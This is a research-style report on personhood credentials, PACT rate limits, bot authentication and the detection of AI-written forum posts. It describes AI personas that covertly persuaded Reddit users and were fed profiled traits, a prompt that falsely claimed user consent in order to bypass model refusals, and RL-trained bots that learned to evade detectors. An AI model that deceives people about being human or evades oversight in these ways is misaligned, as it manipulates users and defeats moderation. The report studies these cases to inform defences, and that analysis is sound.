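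Allowing each person five accounts need not distort votes. A site can use the name of a poll in place of its own name when it asks for a nullifier, so that each person gets one vote per poll however many accounts they have. Nobody can use the nullifier to trace the vote to an account, either. World ID already separates actions within one app in a similar way, according to Buterin. People could still use all five accounts in discussions, but most forums can probably accept that.

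Buterin thinks a fixed number of accounts per person fails against coercion even if the number is larger than one, because an official who knows that everyone has five accounts can demand all five. Buterin is right if the official has s, which would reveal which of the five Ana has used. Without s, Ana could show two and say that she never opened the rest. That is a weak defence against a border officer who can refuse her entry, but it is better than having nothing to withhold.

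A site that allows each person only one account could still help Ana by letting members in good standing close an account and open another. But the site would have to delete the old entry, or its records would show that the same nullifier had belonged to both accounts.

**Pseudonyms that change each period.** If the period in the formula is a month, Ana's phone produces a new number on the first of every month and she can start again. Banned users can do the same, so a spammer who loses an account on 30 November can return on 1 December. If old accounts stay open, the ten employees can also add ten more every month, reaching 120 in a year. If accounts close when the period ends, the employees never have more than ten, but the boiler expert loses ten years of reputation. A one-year period is a reasonable compromise for bans, though Ana might have to wait up to a year to get away.

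Changing the number does little against coercion, because someone with s can also compute the numbers for earlier months. To prevent this, the phone would have to get a new secret at each renewal and delete the old one. Adler and colleagues identify a related difficulty with lost phones. If issuers replace credentials too readily, people will report a loss whenever they want a fresh start. If issuers refuse, someone who loses a phone may lose access to every site that requires a credential.

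Some designs give sites less information than a periodic pseudonym does. In the version that Porcelli thinks could work with the first European wallets, a visitor uses a new anonymous token for each session, so a site can't recognise an abuser who returns the same afternoon. The issuer could stop supplying tokens, but it never sees what anyone does on the site. Porcelli proposes to fix this with a pseudonym for each site and period once wallets support it.

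**Many issuers.** Adler and colleagues prefer this reply. With three trusted issuers, people could hold up to three credentials, and anyone who distrusts iris scans could use a passport instead. Porcelli's general rule for tokens is that a person can appear on one site in one period as at most k₁ + k₂ + … different visitors, where each k is the number of tokens that one of the site's accepted issuers allows. With allowances of 20, 20 and 10, the limit is 50.

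The rule depends on every issuer being honest. An issuer that signs without checking, or that signs for a hostile intelligence agency, can let any number of fake people into every site that accepts it, so a site is only as well protected as its worst issuer allows. The rule also requires each person to have only one pseudonym with each issuer. European wallets, which EU countries must offer by the end of 2026, do not yet enforce this. Their current specification lets users hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete them. Porcelli concludes that a person could return under a new pseudonym and collect another full allowance each time.

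Issuers could restore the one-per-person rule by comparing records to catch people who enrol twice. Adler and colleagues suggest this for issuers that rely on the same state identity card, but they ask when it would be appropriate, because some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid another. A site has a better option where issuers serve different populations. If it accepts credentials from two states that each require residence, few people will qualify for both, and almost everyone in either state can join.

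Buterin also favours many issuers, for a different reason. He argues that a large actor with N identities gains about N² in influence, because a company ten times the size of another has ten times the votes and ten times as much to gain from each. Ideally, then, the price of N identities should rise with N². If one costs 10 cents, five should cost $2.50 and a thousand should cost $100,000. At a flat price, the thousand would cost only $100. He considers the $8 a month that Twitter charged for a checkmark too little to seriously limit abuse.

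Nobody can charge N² directly without counting each person's identities, which brings back the problem. As a practical substitute, Buterin proposes a world with many kinds of identity, such as passports, accounts with large companies, and networks of people who vouch for one another. Most people have a few of these, each additional one takes more effort to get, and an official cannot know how many any one person has. IPTF, a privacy task force in the Ethereum project, suggests that someone might use one identity to vote and another, from a different source, to post under a pseudonym on a research forum. But it warns that weak evidence, such as an email address or a friend's word, is cheap and easy to forge in bulk. The sites that most need protection would therefore accept credentials only from the few strong issuers, leaving their users with fewer accounts.

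Buterin thinks the greatest danger is that nearly everyone gets the same credential. Sites could then accept only that one, and people would be back to one account each. Nothing in the technology prevents this, and sites would have a good reason to do it, since one login button is easier to run than six. Keeping several issuers in use would probably take a law or a policy by large platforms.

A forum like the one in the table would do best with a few accounts per person and one vote per poll. Allowing a few accounts instead of one would raise the mattress company's share of accounts by a few percentage points, but it would also let Ana open another account. A limit of one makes more sense for benefits such as free trials and cash payments, where people would mostly use a second account to claim the benefit again.

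### What people wanted from an issuer

Few studies have asked the public about these credentials. In October 2024, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for a study also called *Personhood Credentials*. They recruited through social media and two paid-research sites, and paid $30 for a 90-minute interview. Ten participants lived in the United States, twelve in the EU or Britain and one in New Zealand. The group was young and well educated. Sixty-one percent were between 25 and 34, 87 percent had a degree, and 65 percent had a background in technology.

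The interviewers first asked how people proved their identity online and what they thought a personhood credential was. They then showed a short explanatory video and discussed six settings: banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and job background checks. Participants then sketched the system they would like and finished with a survey. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes.

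Most participants trusted governments to issue credentials, and nonprofit organisations were the next most trusted. One said that companies should take part only under government supervision. Opinion was more divided about credentials for social media and chatbots, which some participants would accept from a private company. One of them thought government credentials for social media were impractical and didn't want to add "another layer of surveillance". Some favoured nonprofits for these uses as a compromise. The social media example involved a national identity card and a video selfie, which may have put people off more than less intrusive enrolment would have.

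Several participants asked for credentials that expire. One wanted a pass that would last 30 days, six months or a year and prove he was a real person without storing sensitive details. Adler and colleagues propose something similar. Others wanted regular face or fingerprint checks to stop people from sharing credentials. These checks would reduce privacy, because somebody has to keep a record to compare each new scan with.

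Participants disagreed about how many issuers there should be. Three wanted a single issuer, to have one clear point of trust, and three others wanted several. But one of the latter imagined companies keeping synchronised copies of everyone's information, so that each could notice if another misused it. Adler and colleagues want several issuers for nearly the opposite reason, so that no organisation holds much about anyone. Users who agree to "decentralised" credentials may therefore have a very different system in mind from the one designers are promising.

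The share of people who could identify a credential's main purpose rose from 85 to 100 percent after they watched the video, but it didn't settle their doubts about privacy. One woman who had heard of World ID assumed that the company must keep something from the iris scan if it could recognise her later. She preferred email because she knew what information she was giving away. Adler and colleagues list as an open question how people without expertise in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises. This matters because someone who wrongly believes that the government can read their posts may keep quiet online.

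Interviews with 23 volunteers can show what kinds of worry exist but not how common they are, and the sample leaves out most older people and people without degrees. Sharma's 2025 talk on the project, *Verifying Humanness*, gives a total of 27 people in the interviews and design sessions, still a small group. None of the five design themes that Ide and Sharma drew from the interviews concerns second accounts, so the study can't show whether people would accept losing them. Participants trusted governments most as issuers, and governments are also the issuers best able to enrol nearly everyone and to demand that a person reveal an account.

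## The case for limiting and labelling automated traffic instead

Sites would need a trusted issuer much less often if they stopped trying to determine which visitors are people. Mozilla thinks many sites can stop, because they can protect themselves by limiting how much any one visitor does. A site doesn't need to know whether a visitor who stays within the limit is a person, a person's AI agent or a scraper. Other engineers want operators to label their bots so that sites can set separate rules for them.

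Credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords in bulk, depends on volume. Suppose an attacker has a million stolen passwords and a shop allows each visitor 20 login attempts a day. Trying them all as one visitor would take 50,000 days, or about 137 years, but an attacker posing as 50,000 visitors could finish in a day. A rate limit therefore works only if new identities are hard to get.

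Mozilla wants to tie each visitor's limit to something scarce that the visitor already has and an attacker can't easily get in large numbers. A paid subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs anyone else. Phone numbers, email addresses and well-kept accounts on free services take some effort to get. Sites already ask for email addresses partly for this reason, but they can also use them to track people. PACT, the system that Mozilla and its partners are designing, would let one site vouch to the next that a visitor has something scarce without revealing who the visitor is or what the scarce thing is.

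VPN providers are Mozilla's main example. A VPN routes its customers' traffic through its own servers, which hides their IP addresses but also makes thousands of people look like a few very busy ones. Sites often block them all. If the provider could vouch for each subscriber separately, sites could limit each one's traffic without learning who they were.

### How PACT works

In December 2025, Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, filed the proposal with an anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards (W3C, 2025). Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the online shopping platform Shopify.

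PACT builds on Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol meant to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A user solves one puzzle, receives several tokens and later uses one in place of another puzzle. Sites can check that a token is genuine, but they can't tell who received it, even if the CAPTCHA provider helps them. PACT would let many unrelated organisations issue tokens and let sites adjust a visitor's limit afterwards.

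Suppose Ana, who pays for a VPN, visits a home-repair forum for the first time.

1. Ana logs in to her VPN provider's website. The provider acts as an Anchor, the party that vouches for her. It sees that she has paid and gives her browser a few single-use tokens called Endorsements.
2. She opens the forum. Its Moderator, the party that enforces the rate limit, asks her browser for a Credential and lists the Anchors it trusts. The forum can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites.
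3. Her browser spends one Endorsement. It proves that the token came from an Anchor on the list without showing which one, and the Moderator makes sure that nobody can spend the same token there again.
4. The Moderator gives her browser a Credential with a starting balance.
5. When she returns, her browser presents the Credential. The Moderator asks a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the balance is above zero, and then replaces it with a new Credential whose balance may be higher or lower.
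6. If Ana starts posting spam, the Moderator can refuse to return a new Credential.

All this would happen in the background. A visitor without a suitable Endorsement could earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in, so Mozilla expects nobody to be worse off than today.

The Moderator has to change a balance that it cannot see. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, describes one way to do this. The protocol works like a prepaid card whose balance only the holder can read. The holder spends some credits and receives "anonymous change". If Ana has 100 credits and spends one on a page, her browser sends the new balance of 99 in disguised form, with a zero-knowledge proof that it did the subtraction correctly. The Moderator signs the disguised balance without learning the amount. A nullifier stops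 Ana from spending the old balance again.

Credit tokens also limit how many requests a bot can make at once. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains that a holder who spends credits has to wait to get the remainder back before spending more. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, a bot with one credential can make at most ten requests a second, however many credits it has. With another type of token described in the same draft, a holder who is allowed 1,000 requests can send them all at once.

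Ideally, each answer tells the site only whether the visitor is within the limit, but several answers together can reveal much more. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), which sets out the technical design that grew out of PACT, describes how a dishonest Moderator could exploit this. The Moderator gives every visitor a different balance, then repeatedly deducts one credit and asks whether any are left. The number of deductions before the answer changes reveals the balance, and so identifies the visitor. If the Moderator can also choose the threshold each time, it can halve the possibilities with every question and pick out one visitor in a million with twenty questions. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how many questions they answer during a visit, including when the visitor follows links from one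 site to another.

### What it costs to hide the Anchor

An Anchor's name, like the name of a credential's issuer, can reveal something about a visitor. If a cancer charity or a trade union vouched for its members, any site that saw the Anchor's name would learn something about them. A list of all the Anchors a person can use would be worse, because it could identify the person: just 15 common Anchors allow more than 32,000 combinations. PACT therefore includes what Mozilla calls issuer blinding, which hides the Anchor among all those the Moderator trusts, but this gives no protection if the Moderator trusts only one.

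Hiding the Anchor also prevents the Moderator from giving better-vetted visitors more access at the start. Suppose the Moderator would allow bank customers 500 page requests an hour, VPN subscribers 100, and holders of free email accounts 10. Since it can't tell these visitors apart, it has to start them all at 10. It could stop accepting the email provider and start everyone else at 100, but people who have only an email account would have to solve CAPTCHAs again.

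Mozilla responds that a Moderator can raise a visitor's balance after good behaviour. That works for someone who uses the forum every week, but does much less for first-time visitors, the people PACT is mainly meant to help, or for anyone whose browser discards its Credentials. An attacker can also behave well for a while to earn a larger allowance.

The starting allowance matters because an attacker can start over repeatedly. Schlesinger and colleagues put the damage at X × E, where X is how much an attacker can do before losing a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements the attacker holds. Suppose a forum's Moderator needs 50 comments to recognise a spammer, and a $5 monthly VPN subscription comes with four Endorsements. One subscription would buy 200 spam comments at 2.5 cents each. A million comments would cost $25,000, an obstacle for most spammers, though the price depends on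 how quickly the Moderator acts and how many Endorsements the Anchors give out.

Blinding also makes careless Anchors hard to catch. If one of them vouches for thousands of bots, the Moderator sees more abuse but can't tell where it comes from. Mozilla suggests using a system such as Prio, in which several organisations each hold one fragment of every report, meaningless on its own, and together can compute only the totals. A Moderator could then learn, for example, that 30 percent of the visitors from one Anchor were abusive, without learning which ones. In July, Schlesinger and colleagues had yet to write that part of the design. Without it, a cautious Moderator will probably trust only a few large, familiar companies.

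### Why Mozilla rejects device attestation

Phones and computers are scarce too, and their makers can already vouch for them, which is called device attestation. Mozilla objects to two systems that rely on it.

Google's Web Environment Integrity would have told sites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control, because the company vouching for devices would have decided which ones were acceptable and each site would have decided which browsers to let in. A new browser missing from sites' lists could hardly have found users. Google dropped the idea for the web in 2023. In notes from that September, published by the W3C (2023), the speaker also worried that scarce resources could become a barrier to access, a risk that PACT shares.

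Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, protect privacy much better. They use Privacy Pass, so an Apple device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, and sites can't link one visit to another. Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues at Apple, Google, Cloudflare and Fastly drafted the protocol in *Private Access Tokens* (2021). Mozilla credits the tokens with showing that rate limits are useful to sites.

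Mozilla still rejects these tokens, for two reasons. First, a person can get them only by using a device that remains under its manufacturer's control, so if many sites required them, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies. Second, the system can't safely be opened to others, because users could be tracked if the body that vouches for the device colluded with the body that issues the token. Apple can choose a partner it trusts, but nobody could rule out collusion if any site were free to take either role.

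Hardware does have the advantage that a phone costs much more than an email address, so an attacker can't collect thousands of phones cheaply. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog critical of PACT, predicts that abusers will farm tokens from lenient Anchors and that the obvious remedy will be hardware attestation, which would bring back the problem with Google's proposal.

The prediction is plausible because of how PACT sets starting access. An Anchor may vouch for people on any grounds it chooses, so a phone maker could become one. A Moderator that trusted only phone makers could give all its visitors generous starting access, while one that also trusted a free email service would have to give everyone less, which would be less convenient for most visitors. Mozilla relies on each Moderator's freedom to choose its Anchors, but a Moderator can choose only Apple and Google.

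### Bots that identify themselves

A site can give a search engine's crawler more access than an unknown scraper only if it can tell them apart. Web Bot Auth is an effort to let bots identify themselves reliably. A bot's operator publishes a public key under its own domain name, and the bot signs each request with the matching private key. The site looks up the published key and checks the signature. An impostor that copies the bot's name can't produce the signature, so the site can admit, limit or block each operator's bots separately.

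In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a July 2026 draft, Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, and Richard Barnes of Cisco worry that signatures identifying bots would make it easy for sites to discriminate among them. For example, a news site might admit Google's crawler and turn away one from a new search engine. Rescorla and Barnes propose that sites learn only that a bot belongs to an approved group.

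The design borrows PACT's roles. An Anchor vets the bot's operator, for instance by checking that it is a registered company or by charging it $100, and gives it an Endorsement. The bot can use this Endorsement on any number of sites, but only once per site in each period. On each site, it exchanges a zero-knowledge proof for a Credential with a usage limit. It then uses the Credential for ordinary requests, because the proof takes far more computing. Sites may see which Anchor vouched for the bot, so they can set a higher limit for bots from a stricter Anchor.

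| What a site may want to do | With signed requests | With anonymous bot authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much one bot fetches | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as paying | Yes, if the site knows the operator | Yes, if an Anchor checks the condition |
| Serve bots different content from people | Yes | Yes, if the Anchors keep bots and people apart |
| Admit or block one particular bot | Yes | No, except by treating everyone from its Anchor alike |
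| Audit what a particular bot has done | Yes | No |
| Recognise a service that the site itself hired | Yes | No |
| Let a bot visit without the site linking its visits | No | Yes, unless its IP address or behaviour gives it away |

Rescorla and Barnes deliberately leave out deny lists and auditing, because both require the site to know which bot is which. That is a reasonable trade-off for a news site mainly concerned about the cost of serving crawlers. It suits a discussion forum less well, because a moderator who catches a spam bot wants to ban it and read its other posts. Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge in their draft that bots with cheap registrations could collect several Credentials, that two bots could evade limits by dividing sites between them, and that sites would have more trouble spotting patterns such as credential stuffing.

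Labelling helps only with operators who want to be recognised, such as search engines. A company running fake customers has good reason not to sign its requests, so unsigned traffic would still contain both people and disguised bots, and a site would need another way to handle it. For the same reason, Reddit has to combine its "App" label with its own detection of automated accounts that don't declare themselves.

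### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators have tried to make labelling compulsory. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The article also requires anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest to say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Otsuka and colleagues list the article as taking effect in August 2026.

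The duty to disclose suits a customer-service chatbot, whose provider can be identified and located and has a reason to comply. It is much harder to apply to an anonymous operator who builds an agent from a freely downloadable model to deceive people. The exception for text that a person has reviewed is sensible for newspapers, but it also helps a propagandist who reads each post before publishing it. Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent that complies with Article 50 may still break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

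California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A mattress company that ran automated accounts posing as satisfied customers would probably break the law. The University of Zurich's personas, which argued with Reddit users for an experiment, would mostly fall outside it, since they were not selling anything and few of their arguments concerned how to vote. The law also covers only accounts that are almost entirely automated, so it would not apply to an employee who pasted in a chatbot's praise of a mattress.

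Neither law requires a platform to find out who is behind an account. This is their main advantage for privacy, but it is also their main weakness in enforcement, because a regulator has to discover that an account is a bot before it can punish anyone for hiding it.

### What stays under the limit

A rate limit is a strong defence against abuse that depends on high volume. Under a rule of one comment per Endorsement, the operators of the net neutrality bots would have needed nearly 18 million Endorsements. Few opinion campaigns on a forum come close to that size.

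The Zurich personas together posted only about 15 comments a day. One enthusiastic person can write that many, so any limit that allowed for enthusiastic people would also have allowed the whole experiment. At the prices assumed above, a mattress company would need eight VPN subscriptions, costing $40 in total, to give thirty fake customers one Endorsement each. Its employees' own accounts might already provide enough Endorsements.

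A persistent harasser needs even less, because two cruel messages a day would never reach a rate limit. If the forum banned his account, he would need at most one more Endorsement to open another, which would cost $1.25 at the same prices. The forum couldn't tell from the new Credential that the same person had returned, because PACT protects him from tracking just as it protects Ana. A personhood credential with a limit of one account would keep him out until the site's period ended, but Ana would lose her second account too.

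PACT can't ensure that each person votes only once. Someone with a bank account, a phone contract and three subscriptions might collect Endorsements from all five companies. That matters little for reading pages, but it would distort a poll.

AI agents show most clearly how limiting traffic differs from checking for people. An agent that acts for Ana can use her Credential, and Schlesinger and colleagues write that the Moderator can't tell the agent's requests from hers by the Credential alone, which is what they intend. If the agent misbehaves, her balance falls, so she has a reason to supervise it, and nobody has to learn her name. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop made reducing friction for users their highest priority and felt that this should include browser agents, which they regard as software acting for the user.

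That rule works well for booking a restaurant table but poorly for a bereavement group, where members might feel betrayed to learn that a sympathetic reply came from software, even if its owner was entitled to be there. The agent's operator could instead set up its own Anchor, which would let sites recognise agents and treat them differently. But if a site then gave agents less access, the agents' users would have an incentive to lend them their own Credentials instead. PACT can limit how many replies an agent posts for a member of the group, but it can't show that the member wrote them.

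### New gatekeepers

Mozilla rejects device attestation because it hands control to a few companies, but PACT could do the same. Mozilla's main safeguard is to let each site pick its Moderator and each Moderator pick its Anchors. Mozilla admits that the proposal can't reverse the existing concentration among companies that protect sites from abuse, but argues that it won't lock sites in further.

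Large Moderators would still have advantages. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that a Moderator serving many sites sees more of what visitors do, and that an attacker can do less harm when those sites share one limit. Sites would therefore gain by joining the largest Moderator. Cloudflare would be a natural choice because of its existing reach, and a visitor it misjudged could lose access to many unrelated sites at once. The visitor might also find it hard to appeal, because a Moderator that can't link a person's visits can't look up which visits lowered the balance, and so may be unable to explain or correct its mistake.

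Browser makers would have power too. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers could protect users' privacy by holding back an Anchor's Endorsements until enough people have them that no one stands out. A small Anchor would then have to attract many people before its Endorsements worked. A local library that wanted to vouch for its 800 members might never reach the threshold, while a phone company would pass it on its first day.

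Bots would face a similar concentration. Rescorla and Barnes think it would be easiest if bots needed only a few credentials to get into most sites, which would require either a few Anchors or many Anchors that follow a few common policies. They compare this to the web's certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. The comparison suggests that such a system can work on a very large scale, and that sites would depend on a short list of organisations whose names most users never see.

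ai.rud.is argues that outsiders should press for rules about who can issue tokens before anyone deploys the system, because those rules will be hard to change later. The advice seems sound whatever one thinks of the blog's pessimism. A requirement that Moderators accept several kinds of Anchor, including some that don't depend on owning a recent phone, would address the gatekeeping problem more directly than the cryptography can.

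### Progress since June 2026

Much of the technology was in use before PACT. According to Mozilla, Apple uses Privacy Pass for its Private Relay service and for AI requests that it processes on its own servers, Chrome uses it to hide IP addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. In each case a few parties agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works among thousands of sites that have no such agreement.

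PACT was still a plan at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). Some coverage had made it sound more like a humanness check than it is. Techzine wrote that a browser would present tokens to prove that a human was behind a request, but Mozilla's design lets agents use them too. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* more accurately described the visitors as humans or authorised agents, though a token would show only that somebody had vouched for the visitor.

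The standards work is at an early stage. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the design but not a working group, the committee that normally turns a draft into a standard. In August it still listed the architecture as an individual draft, last updated on 6 July. The companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026), offers two ways to make Endorsements and three ways to make Credentials, so browser makers still have to choose which to support.

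Signed bot requests are further along. The IETF's *WG Action* announced a working group for Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, slides that predate the PACT announcement, that Cloudflare and Google were also exploring credit tokens to limit AI agents. Rescorla and Barnes caution that their own anonymous version has not had significant security analysis. Their draft expires on 20 January 2027 and the PACT architecture on 7 January, unless the engineers publish new versions first.

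## What a posting history proves, and what it gives away

Rate limits don't help a reader tell whether software wrote a particular reply, but the reader can check the account's earlier posts unless the owner has hidden them. Someone trying to identify the owner can read the same posts. The case for open histories therefore depends on how well they help readers detect agents and how easily they can be used to identify people. Researchers have tested both since 2025.

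### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

University of Zurich researchers ran AI personas on r/changemyview and measured persuasion by counting "deltas", the points that posters award to replies that change their minds. They described their method in a summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

Their software chose posts that could be answered without knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each one a type of reply. For "generic" replies, language models received only the post. For "personalised" replies, they also received traits that another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. A model trained on comments that had already won deltas wrote the "community-aligned" replies. For each type, the system drafted 16 candidates, ran a knockout tournament with a model as judge, and posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked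 that every comment was harmless before it was posted.

By March 2025 the accounts had replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that had since disappeared, leaving 478. Community-aligned replies won a delta 9 percent of the time, about half as often as personalised or generic replies but about three times as often as people's replies. The sample was too small to show whether personalising helped. The true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 25 percent for personalised replies and from 12 to 23 percent for generic ones. The advantage over people is much clearer, with personalised replies doing better than about 99 percent of members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year.

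No member raised a suspicion of AI, although the accounts' open profiles might have shown contradictions. As the researchers describe the system, it did not give the models their account's earlier posts, so an account could have claimed one life story in one thread and a conflicting one in the next. An operator could easily prevent this by giving an agent a list of its earlier claims.

Reddit was better than its users at detecting the fake accounts. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers started 34 accounts, and 21 of them had their posts hidden from everyone else within two weeks. Reddit's chief legal officer, in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. Reddit probably didn't identify them by their writing, since the 13 surviving accounts used the same models.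 Sign-up details or shared connections are likelier clues. The 13 survivors continued for months and earned more than 10,000 karma.

### The dispute over consent

The moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025. The community bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. The researchers replied that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

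The faculty's ethics committee had warned the researchers beforehand that the study was exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The advice was not binding. The university initially described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication, but it formally warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and permanently stopped using the data, Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported.

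Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people. The researchers' argument about behaviour explains why they couldn't warn each poster, but not why they didn't tell the moderators, who can keep a secret and regularly help researchers who approach them first.

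404 Media also published the instructions given to the model that profiled users, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. AI companies train models to refuse some harmful requests, and a sentence like that may be enough to get around a refusal.

### How well readers can tell

The Zurich posters had no particular reason to suspect anything, but people who know that some of the text is artificial do only a little better at spotting it. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of discussions under the same Reddit post, one real and one written by a model, and asked which was real. Participants chose correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They scored 66 percent against GPT-4o and 56 percent against Llama 3 70B, both now old models.

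The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge because they contain more clues. Accuracy peaked at eight comments but fell close to chance at sixteen, and length made no significant difference overall. Participants may have got tired. That is a bad sign for anyone relying on readers to work through years of somebody's posts.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested readers on single posts. They correctly identified 67.3 percent of the human-written posts but only 43.0 percent of the AI-altered ones. They tended to assume a human author unless something seemed wrong. Asking the model not to sound like AI made little difference to how often readers detected it.

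Forum regulars see the same accounts repeatedly, which might help them spot bots. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted political and health messages and had learned by trial and error to avoid an automatic detector. Participants could report any account they suspected and received a bonus for accuracy, but were not told whether they were right.

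Participants reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots and 35 were people. Nobody reported the other 38 bots, and participants did not improve over the five days. Combining their judgements helped. Accounts that only one person reported were bots 47 percent of the time, while six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots. Only 86 of the recruits took an active part, so these figures are rough.

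### How well software can tell

Software now recognises AI-written text far better than readers do, if the text is long enough. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models 36,427 documents and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught the same share and flagged no human texts.

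*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) supports this with a smaller sample. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, including Reddit posts. But a detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still wrongly flag about 1.5 percent of human texts overall, which matters on a large forum.

The documents in the larger study averaged 751 words, and many forum comments run to a sentence or two. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why short texts cause trouble. Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word), average the scores and flag the text if the average is above a threshold. Averages of a few scores vary more than averages of many, so more human texts cross the line by chance. If the threshold wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts at 200 tokens, and people's average score stays the same at every length, the error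 rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n/200)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This gives 5 percent at 100 tokens and 12 percent at 50.

Their experiments supported this for Binoculars, a freely available detector whose average score for human text is stable. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human passages at 200 tokens, it flagged 29 percent at 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length restored the 5 percent rate, but Binoculars then caught only about 11 percent of AI passages at 10 tokens and 59 percent at 200. The study covers three older detectors and two open models, so the strongest current models may well do better on short comments.

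A posting history helps a detector tell people from agents because it supplies many texts to check. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old detector from OpenAI flagged 1.7 percent of 59,947 Reddit posts. At that rate, a person with 100 comments would have one or two flagged on average. If the detector caught only a third of an agent's 100 comments, a rule that acts on ten or more flagged comments would separate the person from the agent almost perfectly, as long as the detector's mistakes were independent.

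A detector's errors on one person's posts often aren't independent, because a writing style that misleads it once will probably do so again. The same study found a flag rate of 1.9 percent for people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent for other Reddit users. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have come from AI. Still, a person with an unusual style would be flagged year after year, and a rule based on the whole history would count those repeated flags as proof of AI use.

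Detecting AI text is also different from detecting an account that AI runs. A person who has a chatbot tidy up every comment still controls the account. Desai and colleagues count such text as AI prose, and the models flagged about 80 percent of it. Detectors that judge accounts do less well. In the five-day experiment, one labelled every account a bot, and most of the rest performed near chance until the researchers retrained them on data from the experiment.

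*MAG-Bot* (2026) shows how a short posting history can help a bot pass as human. A single language model classified one bot as human, with 88 percent confidence, because it had a plausible academic identity, a natural tone and few posts, like a person who rarely logs in. A system that assessed behaviour, language and context separately identified it as a bot, though with only 58 percent confidence. That system also raised more false alarms on human accounts that were run by institutions or kept to a narrow purpose.

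### Few bots, many false alarms

On the forum imagined earlier, with 2,000 bots among 100,000 accounts, a detector that classifies 98 percent of accounts correctly still flags as many people as bots.

The table applies the measured error rates to the same forum. It assumes that bots write everything with AI and that each text detector checks one text per account.

| Method | Bots flagged, of 2,000 | People flagged, of 98,000 | Flagged accounts that are bots |
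|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined detector | 1,900 | 1,960 | 49% |
| Readers' reports, at the rates in the five-day experiment | 1,050 | 15,200 | 6% |
| Binoculars on 10 tokens | 210 | 4,900 | 4% |
| Binoculars on 200 tokens | 1,180 | 4,900 | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon on a long text | 1,940 | 10 | Over 99% |

The last row is the best case. On recent news articles that Pangram considered human, the same model flagged 0.5 percent, a rate that would flag 490 people on this forum. Some of those articles may have come from new AI models, so the true error rate is uncertain. Readers on a real forum would also look at far fewer accounts than the number used in the table.

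The result depends as much on the share of bots as on the detector. If 20 percent of the accounts were bots, the imagined detector would flag 19,000 bots and 1,600 people, so 92 percent of the flagged accounts would be bots. A forum that doesn't know its share of bots can't know how likely a flag is to be right, but it could estimate this by closely checking a random sample of flagged accounts before punishing anyone.

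### Matching a history to a name

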